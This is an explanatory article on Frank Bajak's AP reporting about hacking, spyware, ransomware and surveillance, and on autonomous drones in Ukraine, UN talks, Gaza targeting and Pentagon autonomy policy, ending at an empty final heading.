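# Frank Bajak's AP reporting on AI in warfare, surveillance and cybersecurity

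## Career and reporting on hacking, spyware and surveillance

Frank Bajak is a journalist who covered Latin America and later technology for the Associated Press (AP). Between January 2023 and May 2024 he wrote a small group of long articles on artificial intelligence in war, espionage and computer security. They range from drones that might choose their own targets to hackers looking for flaws in chatbots. The articles are worth reading together because they record what soldiers, executives, hackers and intelligence officials said about AI in the year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, often including predictions readers can now check. Most of his technology reporting, though, dealt with computer break-ins, ransomware and surveillance, and he wrote about AI only late in that work.

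Bajak was the AP's first technology editor, according to *Anick Jesdanun, longtime Associated Press technology writer, dies at 51*, the agency's 2020 obituary of a colleague, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The dates of that job are uncertain, but he was probably running the technology desk by September 11, 2001. In a tribute that PEN America reprinted, Bajak remembered being with Jesdanun in the AP's New York offices that day and Jesdanun asking him for instructions.

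He later moved to Lima, Peru, as chief of Andean news. Washington Examiner's *Frank Bajak* includes his 2012 articles on the announcement of peace talks between Colombia and the FARC rebels, Peru's cocaine trade and a rights group's report on the intimidation of government critics in Venezuela. He also ran the AP's Caracas operation for a time in 2013. In August 2014 Columbia University named him a winner of the Maria Moors Cabot Prize, the oldest award in international journalism, which honors reporting on Latin America and the Caribbean. Columbia said it chose him because he was "fast on the keys when news is breaking" and then quick to supply the background, according to KSL's *AP's Frank Bajak among Cabot Prize winners*. Caracas Chronicles' *Frank + Laura + Tamoa's Special Day (Updated)* (2014) highlighted his story with Fabiola Sanchez on Venezuela's colectivos, the militant groups that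 support the government.

His acceptance speech, one of the few places where he speaks for himself, was about data security. Vision Newspaper's *Cabot Prize goes to 6 journalists for their work* reports him saying that journalists who want people to trust them with delicate data must know how to protect it, or "the information war will be ours to lose."

By March 2018 he was back on the technology team, now in Boston. That month he and a Houston Chronicle reporter published a pollution investigation, *Hurricane Harvey's toxic impact deeper than public told* (Bajak and Olsen, 2018). The Associated Press credited him with cataloging more than 100 industrial spills from the storm, most of which officials never investigated. From about 2019 his byline appears mainly on stories about hacking and surveillance. His latest bylines are from May 2024. Fortune's list of his articles, *Frank Bajak*,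 ends on May 23, and PBS NewsHour's *Frank Bajak, Associated Press* ends on May 24.

### Wire copy and its vocabulary

The AP is a wire service, a cooperative news agency whose articles many outlets print, often in different versions and under different headlines. Its customers now include companies other than newspapers and broadcasters. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had contracted with the AP to deliver news through its Gemini chatbot, and that the prediction market Kalshi had agreed to buy the agency's US election data.

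The headline above a Bajak article may not be his. The Independent in London ran his April 2024 story on Microsoft as *Scathing federal report rips Microsoft for shoddy security* (Bajak, 2024), while Fortune used the phrase "cascade of errors" in its headline. The text can change too, as the NSO Group story below shows.

A wire reporter writes for outlets across the political spectrum, so most judgments come from named sources. Claims without attribution are the article's own, and there are more of them than one might expect. For example, a 2021 story with Bajak's byline calls NSO Group "the world's most infamous hacker-for-hire company", which is the AP's own description. Neither attributed nor unattributed claims are good evidence of what Bajak privately thinks. Quartz lists him and his colleague Michael Liedtke on a review of *Means of Control*, a book about US surveillance. The headline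 calls the rise of that surveillance "disturbing", but an editor may well have chosen the word. His social media reposts aren't statements of his views either.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human chooses the target and software completes the attack. Much of the argument about military AI concerns the move from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous weapons. Spyware is software that someone secretly installs on a phone or computer to copy its contents and track its user. Generative AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or code.

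### Cameras, phones and cars

In March 2021 a group of hackers broke into Verkada, a California startup that runs security cameras for other organizations and stores the footage on its own cloud servers. Bloomberg News reported the story first. The main source for the AP's story, *Security camera hack exposes dangers of mass surveillance* (O'Brien and Bajak, 2021), is one of the hackers, Tillie Kottmann of Switzerland, who talked to the agency in an online chat. Kottmann said the group had found valid credentials for a "super" administrator account on the internet and used them to log in. The hackers said that for two days they could watch live feeds from potentially tens of thousands of cameras in hospitals, schools, jails and offices, including Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman killed 26 people in 2012.

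Two technology companies, Cloudflare and Okta, confirmed that the hackers had reached cameras at their offices, though Okta had no evidence that anyone had watched the live streams. An Alabama sheriff took the cameras in the county jail offline. The Sandy Hook claim rests on Kottmann alone, since the school superintendent did not return the reporters' calls. Tesla, whose Chinese facility seemed to appear in the footage, did not respond either. Verkada said it had disabled all its internal administrator accounts, notified the police and begun to investigate the extent of the breach. *Security Breach of Surveillance Start-Up Exposes Private Residences, Schools, Companies* (2021), from EPIC, a privacy group that wants a ban on facial recognition, gave a higher estimate of around 150,000 cameras.

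The Verkada product that the hackers broke into used AI, although the break-in itself did not. A feature called "Person History" let customers recognize and track individual faces, along with attributes such as clothing color and likely gender, although not every customer used it. SecureWorld (2021) described the same software as able to flag unusual motion and search stored video for a particular person. This makes a stolen password more useful than it would be with ordinary cameras, because an intruder may be able to search for someone by name or face instead of watching hours of footage. O'Brien and Bajak do not report that the hackers did so. The expert they quote, Elisa Costante of the security firm Forescout, was troubled mainly by how little skill the hack had taken. Later that month the US Justice Department announced Kottmann's indictment on computer fraud and identity theft charges,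 but according to Prison Legal News' *Hackers Breach Thousands of Security Cameras*, the charges concerned conduct from before the Verkada hack.

Nine months later, Suderman, Tucker and Bajak (2021) reported in *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* that someone had used the Israeli company's Pegasus spyware to hack the iPhones of 11 State Department employees in Uganda. The article describes this as the first known use of Pegasus against US government personnel. The diplomatic stakes were larger than in the earlier story, but the sourcing was much thinner. The number and location came from one person, whom the AP did not name because that person was not authorized to discuss an ongoing investigation. It was not known who had done the hacking or what they were after.

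Reuters had broken the news earlier that day. DW's *Israeli spyware used to spy on US officials* (2021) included both agencies' figures. Reuters had four sources and counted nine victims, while the AP counted 11. The event is therefore reasonably well supported, but the exact number of victims is uncertain.

NSO's reply differs between two versions of the article. In a shorter and apparently earlier version, which MarketBeat (2021) published, the company said that it had ended the relevant customers' access and had no way to know whom its customers were targeting. In the later version, NSO said it had shut down all the "potentially relevant" customers after a question about the Ugandan phones, and threatened to sue them if the allegations proved true. NSO maintained that it did not operate the system that remotely manages the hacks and had no access to the data its customers collected. Researchers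 who had tracked Pegasus for years disputed this in the later version. They said they had confirmed centralized control of operations after a phone was infected, and that NSO's government clients were incapable of running the online infrastructure. The shorter version lacks this rebuttal, which addresses the point that matters most for NSO's responsibility.

The story did not involve AI. Bajak followed it up in February 2024, when he and Aamer Madhani covered a new US policy of refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware against journalists, activists and perceived dissidents.

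Cars collect personal data without any hacking. In *‘Wiretaps on wheels’*, Bajak (2023) reported a study by the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The researchers read the privacy notices of 25 car brands and failed all of them. Nineteen of the carmakers reserved the right to sell personal data. Half would share it with a government or the police on a "request", without a court order. Only Renault and Dacia, neither of which sells cars in North America, let drivers have their data deleted. Nissan's notice covered immigration status, race, health diagnoses and "sexual activity", but did not explain how the company would learn about drivers' sexual activity. Six companies said they could collect genetic information.

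These findings show what companies permit themselves to do, not necessarily what they do. Lawyers draft privacy notices broadly, so a clause allowing a company to collect genetic information is poor evidence that any car has ever done it. Mozilla (2023) kept to this distinction in its announcement, saying that brands "can" collect and "can" share or sell data, and Bajak mostly did too. Fortune's headline, which described cars as "probably selling your personal information", goes a little further than the evidence. The phrase "wiretaps on wheels" comes from Albert Fox Cahn, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, not from Bajak.

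Bajak pressed hardest in the article when seeking the industry's response. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade group for most carmakers selling in the US, objected to Cahn's description and said it wanted a federal privacy law. The AP then asked whether the group would support letting buyers automatically opt out of data collection and have existing data deleted. Spokesman Brian Weiss said the group "has concerns" about a complete opt-out, for safety reasons, but favored more control over the use of data in marketing. Nissan and Tesla did not immediately respond. The article does not discuss AI, but Nissan's notice allowed the company to draw "inferences" about a driver's psychological trends, intelligence and aptitudes, a kind of profiling that would require software.

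### Ransomware, I-Soon and Microsoft

Ransomware, which criminals use to lock up or steal an organization's files and demand money to restore them or keep them private, was Bajak's steadiest subject in these years. Fortune's *Frank Bajak* list for 2021 and 2022 includes his articles on the attack that crippled a US pipeline network, written with Mae Anderson; on officials' efforts to stop ransom payments; and on the disruption of the Los Angeles school district, written with Stefanie Dazio. In July 2023 he reported on what had happened to children's records after such attacks. Criminals had put sexual assault case files from the Minneapolis schools online, and three months later administrators had still not kept their promise to inform individual victims. Federal law required hospitals to notify victims, but not schools. A month later he covered the first White House meeting on ransomware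 in schools. AI was not central to any of these articles.

The AP did original reporting on the leaked files of I-Soon, or Anxun in Mandarin, a private Chinese company that sold hacking services to the police and other state bodies. In mid-February 2024, someone posted hundreds of pages of its contracts, product manuals, marketing slides and staff lists online. To address the possibility of forgery, Bajak and Kang (2024), in *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*, found two I-Soon employees, who confirmed the leak and said that the company and the police were both investigating it. Dake Kang reported from Chengdu, where one of the company's offices was open as usual. One employee said staff were told at a meeting to "continue working as normal." The AP withheld both employees' names for fear of retribution. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cited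 the AP's interviews as support for the files' authenticity.

The documents described tools for unmasking users of foreign social media, breaking into email accounts and flooding platforms with pro-Beijing content, as well as devices disguised as power strips that could compromise a Wi-Fi network. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the security firm SentinelOne, thought the $55,000 price for hacking Vietnam's economy ministry was low. Cary also found a spreadsheet of stolen data and counted 14 governments among the targets. A draft contract included an offer to help police in Xinjiang track Uyghurs, the region's native Muslim people, across Central and Southeast Asia.

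Bajak and Kang wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had signed the Xinjiang contract, and that the leak revealed no especially novel or potent tools. The AP's initial review of the files found a few mentions of NATO in chat records but no sign of a successful hack of a NATO country. The article adds that Chinese state hackers may still be trying to hack the US and its allies. Cary suggested that evidence of NATO hacks might be missing because releasing it would be so inflammatory that a leaker inside China would run a greater risk. Marketing material is also unreliable evidence of what a company can do. I-Soon refused an interview. China's Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond about the leak, though a spokeswoman had said days before that the US was itself working to compromise Chinese infrastructure. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* later strengthened the central claim that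 the company served the state by connecting it to several hacking groups that analysts had already tied to China, including RedAlpha and RedHotel. The article is about people and conventional software, not AI.

Six weeks later Bajak reported on a Chinese operation against the US government. Hackers had entered Microsoft's email service in May 2023 and read the mail of senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration had set up to study major incidents, published its findings in April 2024. Bajak (2024) summarized them in *Microsoft committed a ‘cascade of errors’*, reporting that the hackers reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people, stayed in some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and downloaded some 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board judged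 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred."

The board's complaint about candor was arguably more damaging. In a September 2023 blog post, Microsoft said it believed it had found the likely root cause of the hack. According to the board, Microsoft still had not found it, and did not correct the post until mid-March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. The board wanted Microsoft to stop adding features to its cloud services until security had substantially improved. Bajak was reporting on an official investigation, so his job was largely to select from its findings, though the phrase "scathing indictment" in his opening line is his article's own characterization. Microsoft did not contest the findings in its statement. It thanked the board, said its attackers were well-resourced states operating "without meaningful deterrence", and conceded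 that it needed a new culture of security engineering.

AI had no role in that breach, although Bajak had written weeks earlier about Microsoft's finding that state hackers were starting to use generative AI. Questions about Microsoft's security continued after the board's report. In *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*, Schneier (2026) pointed to a ProPublica investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for government work. FedRAMP, the federal program that vets such products, had approved it with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, even though its reviewers complained that they lacked confidence in their own assessment because of Microsoft's security documentation.

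## AI weapons in Ukraine and Gaza

Bajak's first long article about AI in war, *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*, appeared ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He and his co-author, Hanna Arhirova, reported that the war could soon put the first fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. The Gazette (2023), a Colorado newspaper, ran the story on January 3. The dateline is Kyiv, but Bajak worked from Boston, with help from AP reporters in Washington, San Francisco and Turkey. One of the main interviews took place near the front, so Arhirova or another colleague presumably conducted it.

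The article forecasts that the longer the war lasts, the more likely drones are to pick and attack targets without human help. It attributes this central forecast to "military analysts, combatants and artificial intelligence researchers". The comparison that follows, with the introduction of the machine gun, has no source, so it is the AP's own. Although the headline alone gives a different impression, the AP also says in its own voice, in the article's most careful sentence, that there were no confirmed cases of a country sending robots into combat that had killed entirely on their own.

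### How the Switchblade and the Warmate divide the work

Bajak and Arhirova describe the American Switchblade 600 and the Polish Warmate most closely. Both are loitering munitions, drones that carry a warhead, wait in the air near a possible target and then destroy themselves by flying into it. An operator watches live video from the drone's camera and chooses what to hit. The drone can stay over the target for minutes until there is a clean shot, and software then completes the attack. These weapons are semi-autonomous because a person chooses every target.

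The article describes the software's role only briefly, saying "AI finishes the job." *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains this step in Ukrainian-made drones in more detail. A module about the size of a bar of soap holds a chip and sometimes a camera. Its software detects objects in the picture, classifies them as tanks, trucks or people, and tracks the chosen one from frame to frame while steering the drone toward it. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes a kit that locks onto a target from a kilometer away and can follow vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h.

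Designers want drones to do more without an operator because of radio jamming. The drone sends video to the operator and receives commands over a radio link, and a jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. If the link fails after the operator has chosen a target, tracking software can keep following it without the operator, but if the link fails earlier, nobody can choose a target and the drone is wasted. A drone that also chose its own target would not need the link at all. The manufacturers were referring to this capability when they told the AP that Ukraine could make their weapons fully independent without much trouble.

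Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* mentions another way around jamming, which is to use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, though these have their own drawbacks. Autonomy also appeals to an army short of soldiers, because one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

### What the sources predicted

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step" and said Ukraine was doing a lot of research in that direction. He thought that "the potential for this is great in the next six months," but he did not say that such drones would be fighting by the summer of 2023.

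Lt. Col. Yaroslav Honchar co-founded Aerorozvidka, a nonprofit that turned cheap commercial drones into weapons. He argued that people cannot take in information and make decisions as fast as machines, but Ukraine's military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons at the time. "We have not crossed this line yet," Honchar said, and he drew attention to the "yet". His testimony is probably the most useful in the article because it describes a rule then in force and comes from an officer who would have known about it.

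Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, gave the most specific forecast. He said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", but that policy would have to change to take the human out of the decision. He expected that change in about three years, or around the start of 2026.

The article had less evidence about Russia. Russian officials claimed that their Lancet drone could operate with full autonomy, but the AP described Russia's claims to AI weaponry as unproven. Honchar reasoned that Russia, given how it had treated Ukrainian civilians, would already have used autonomous killer drones if it had them. Adam Bartosiewicz, a vice president of the Warmate's maker, WB Group, agreed that the Russians would have no scruples. The argument isn't very strong, because an army without scruples may still hold back a weapon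 that misses too often. Neither country's defense ministry answered when the AP asked whether it had used autonomous weapons offensively and whether it would give them up if the other side did.

Toby Walsh, an Australian academic who campaigns against killer robots, was less concerned with timing than with proliferation. He feared that the weapons would spread much more easily than nuclear weapons, and that whoever can get a robot to kill one person "can get it to kill a thousand." He hoped for agreement on some limits, including a ban on systems that use facial recognition or other data to identify or attack individuals or categories of people.

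Later evidence mostly supports Walsh on proliferation. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software, according to CSIS, and most developers run their models on the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, according to Euromaidan Press. Encryption slows the spread a little. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the onboard software makes it much harder to copy. ZIR's software may already conflict with Walsh's proposed limit, because ZIR trained it to recognize infantry as well as tanks and artillery, and infantry are arguably a category of people.

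### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Bajak and Arhirova wrote that a fully autonomous attack in Ukraine "might not even be a first." A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, in fully automatic mode, killed an unspecified number of combatants in Libya's civil war in 2020. The AP first gave the wrong year for the report and later corrected it. The article calls the report inconclusive. A spokesman for STM, the manufacturer, said the report relied on "speculative, unverified" information and that nobody should take it seriously. He told the AP that the Kargu-2 cannot attack a target until the operator tells it to.

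STM's denial may be true, though the company had an obvious interest in making it. From the ground, an attack by a drone that chose its own target looks the same as an attack by one whose operator chose it. The difference is in the software settings and the record of radio traffic, which usually only the maker and the user have. Most later claims of this kind, including any from Ukraine, will be hard to verify for the same reason.

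### Ukraine since 2023

For a study covering events up to December 2024, long after Fedorov's six months had ended, CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" and that people still made the decisions to attack. AI handled separate tasks, such as sorting drone footage, recognizing vehicles and steering drones over the last stretch to a target. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

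Reports can easily mislead on this point. That December, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but it was not autonomous, because people were steering the machines by remote control.

Nawabi attributed the delay to policy and thought the technology was nearly ready, while CSIS concluded that the main obstacle was the technology, AI in particular. Both may be right about different things. It is fairly easy to make a drone attack whatever its software selects, but much harder to make the software reliably select the right target in fog or snow and among decoys. An army needs that reliability before it can let the weapon choose targets near its own troops. Bajak and Arhirova noted this disagreement in 2023, writing that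 drones could already recognize armored vehicles from cataloged images but that experts disagreed on whether the drones would spare noncombatants.

AI weapons still drew complaints about reliability in 2026. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, and concluded that weapons able to navigate, find, choose and strike a target without a pilot did not yet exist. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. The Russians had also learned to confuse the software. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases, they repainted their aircraft and laid tires on them so that the planes would no longer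 match the stored images.

Some of the people interviewed were more bullish. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That number seems to be the software's confidence in its answers, not how often they are correct. A drone developer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", thought that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected more adoption within 18 months. This view does not fit easily with the outlet's conclusion, and the forecast is much the same kind as Fedorov's.

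Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to determine the target, after which the drone could increasingly pursue it alone. The AP described the same division of labor for the Switchblade in January 2023.

Despite the pressure that jamming created to let drones choose their own targets, people kept that role for so long probably in part because semi-autonomous drones worked well enough. CSIS reports that automating navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. These figures warrant some caution because the people interviewed included some who make and sell the equipment. But if the figures are even roughly right, an army can avoid most of the harm from jamming while a person still picks the target, and removing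 that person adds much less.

Arhirova returned to the subject in 2026 with Gatopoulos in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. They interviewed Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Defense Ministry's new AI center. Tsvok expected a battlefield of networked smart weapons "within three to five years", but he said the goal was "being efficient on the battlefield", not killer robots or complete autonomy. Three years earlier, Fedorov had called killer robots inevitable. The change of tone may reflect experience, or it may reflect Tsvok's audience, since his center receives money from the British Defence Ministry and Ukraine is courting other Western partners.

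It is harder to establish whether any drone has killed someone without a human decision in the meantime. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP story, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances in conflict zones, though not widely. The situation Honchar qualified with "yet" has lasted longer than most of the article's sources expected, at least in ordinary practice in Ukraine.

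### The talks in Geneva

In January 2023, Bajak and Arhirova reported that nine years of informal UN talks on killer drones had achieved little. The United States and Russia were among the powers opposing a ban, and the last session, in December 2022, had ended with no new round scheduled. Diplomacy seemed close to failure, and activists who had spent years trying to ban the drones now thought they would have to settle for restricting their offensive use.

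The talks resumed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. At a conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. After a week, the delegates agreed on November 21 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

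The verb mattered a good deal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how it got into the text. A clear majority had at first backed negotiating a legally binding protocol. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still had countries agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. This is a partisan's account, since Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the events happened behind closed doors. He blames both countries equally in his headline, but describes Russia as the one holding out in the final hours. He faults the United States mainly for helping to weaken the text before that.

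### Gaza

Bajak does not appear to have written about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. His reporting on Israeli technology concerned spyware. The AP's major investigation of AI in the Gaza war, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), came out nine months after his latest bylines. It credits six other reporters with contributing, but not Bajak. Its one direct link to his Ukraine article is Garance Burke, who had contributed to that article from San Francisco.

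Their main finding is that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology soared after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. By March 2024 its use of their AI was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to the attack, according to internal company information that the AP reviewed. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. The usage figures show how much AI the military bought, but not how many strikes depended on it or how many civilians died as a result. The best evidence of harm is one intelligence officer's statement that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The military replied that its analysts work with high-ranking officers to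 examine proposed targets independently, and that AI produces targets faster without making them less accurate. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

The problem in Gaza differs from the one in Ukraine, where the worry is that a fully autonomous drone will mistake a tractor for a tank with nobody there to stop it. In Gaza, by the military's account, software proposes targets and people approve them. The worry is that this approval means little, because officers are handling more targets more quickly and it takes an extra step to listen to the original recording of a call. A ban on weapons that attack without a human decision would not cover such a system. Walsh's proposal might, since it includes systems that "identify or attack" people. Some campaigners now treat the two problems as one. In a statement that Løvold quoted after the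 Geneva conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as autonomous weapons technology.

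## The Pentagon's AI programs and drone swarms

In late 2023, Bajak turned from the war in Ukraine to the US military's plans for AI. C4ISRNet, a defense news site, published his article on November 26 as *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). The computer security site SecurityWeek ran it as *Pentagon’s AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Both headlines are about weapons, but much of the article describes AI that tracks objects in space or helps mechanics.

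Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced the Replicator program that August. The Pentagon wanted to field several thousand autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China, and to make them cheap enough that commanders would accept losing them. Hicks described them as "small, smart, cheap, and many." Bajak reported that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told him the Pentagon might be vague partly to keep rivals guessing, but that planners might also still be working out what they wanted.

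Hicks later said that Replicator also had the more bureaucratic aim of showing that the Pentagon could take technology from a working prototype to mass production with the legal powers and money it already had. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history she wrote with her former speechwriter, describes the gap between those stages as a "valley of death" where promising military technology tends to get stuck (Hicks and Sherman, 2026).

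### More than 800 projects

The Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects at the time, many of them still in testing. Most helped people understand data or save effort. Machina, a Space Force prototype, tracked more than 40,000 objects in space. It used image recognition and language models to select what to follow, then scheduled thousands of observations a night across a worldwide network of telescopes.

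The Air Force used machine learning to predict repairs on more than 2,600 aircraft, including B-1 bombers. Tom Siebel, whose company C3 AI held the contract, said the models identified possible failures dozens of hours in advance. Siebel was describing his own company's product, and the article gives no figure for false alarms.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's robotics center, told Bajak that the military's AI "augments people" and that none of it was "running around on its own." Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said the department was still struggling to adopt the previous breakthrough in machine learning.

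The software has improved since then, but Cummings's description still fits much of it. An expert told Good Morning America (2026) that a model from around 2019 could count 20 people in a drone photograph, while a newer one can also detect that none of them were there the day before and describe the weapons and vehicle beside them. It can nearly write the first draft of an intelligence report, which a human analyst then reviews.

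### "Little dispute"

The article's boldest claim is that there was "little dispute" among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the US would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Bajak wrote this in the AP's own voice and quoted nobody making the prediction. He added that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts thought faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used drones in swarms.

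The officials Bajak quoted were cautious. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the Pentagon's first AI director, trusted weapons to operate autonomously only if they were purely defensive, like the Phalanx system that protects ships from missiles. He worried less about weapons making their own decisions than about weapons failing to work as advertised or killing noncombatants or friendly troops.

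Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised that there would always be a "responsible agent" who understood a system's limits, had trained with it and took responsibility for using it. He refused to generalize about when AI would be reliable enough to kill. For example, he trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but not its lane-keeping feature.

An officer who launches a drone that then picks its own targets is still a responsible agent in Martell's sense, so Martell could keep his promise even if the AP's forecast came true. Cummings does not contradict the forecast either, because she was describing 2023. The article also raises the harder question of whether anyone could establish that such weapons worked before commanders wanted to use them.

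Jane Pinelis, who had run AI assurance in Martell's office before moving to Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, worried about that. The Pentagon had trouble hiring people to test AI because computer scientists with doctorates could earn more than its most senior generals. Testing standards were also immature, according to a National Academy of Sciences report that Bajak cited. Pinelis said the department still assumed it had time to do the work properly, but if war came first, "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision."

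### Directive 3000.09

Bajak could not establish whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, and a spokeswoman would not say. He wrote that a 2012 directive required such an assessment. The requirement dates from 2012, but the Pentagon had reissued the directive ten months before his article, in a new version that Hicks approved.

The main rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions,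 against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator.

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it reaches the troops, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. If engineers later change the software or intended targets so much that the weapon is no longer covered by these approvals, it must go through both rounds again.

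The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by shooting at incoming objects rather than people. Phalanx seems to belong in this second group, so Shanahan's distinction roughly matches the directive's. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the work, told reporters it was "not a major policy change," according to Inside Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and that the rules still did not cover the CIA. Bajak's readers therefore missed little by reading only about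 the older version.

A bigger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, which put the deadline in early September. No new version seems to have been publicly announced by early December.

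On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require a way for operators to stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

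That cut is close to the situation Pinelis feared. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, NPR).

Bajak wrote that the US would soon field a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Three years later, by July 2026, there had been no reports of an offensive one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but the Pentagon had not directly denied fielding one. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous may depend more on policy than engineering. The Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril, can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to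 attack. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, outsiders could not easily tell if users stopped requiring that decision.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Bajak's 2023 article presents technology companies mainly as suppliers competing for contracts. By 2026 one such company, Anthropic, was arguing with the Pentagon about how the military could use its Claude models. The Pentagon had decided that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association described as unprecedented.

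The directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its review, so "any lawful use" can include them, and Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government's own. The government's reason for resisting appears in the June memorandum, which the White House framed as protecting soldiers who depend on AI systems for their missions. It calls for contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade these systems. On this view, the chain of command should decide how to use a weapon. The argument for a supplier's restriction is that it would survive changes in military policy, which can happen quickly, as the order to rewrite the directive showed.

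### What happened to Replicator

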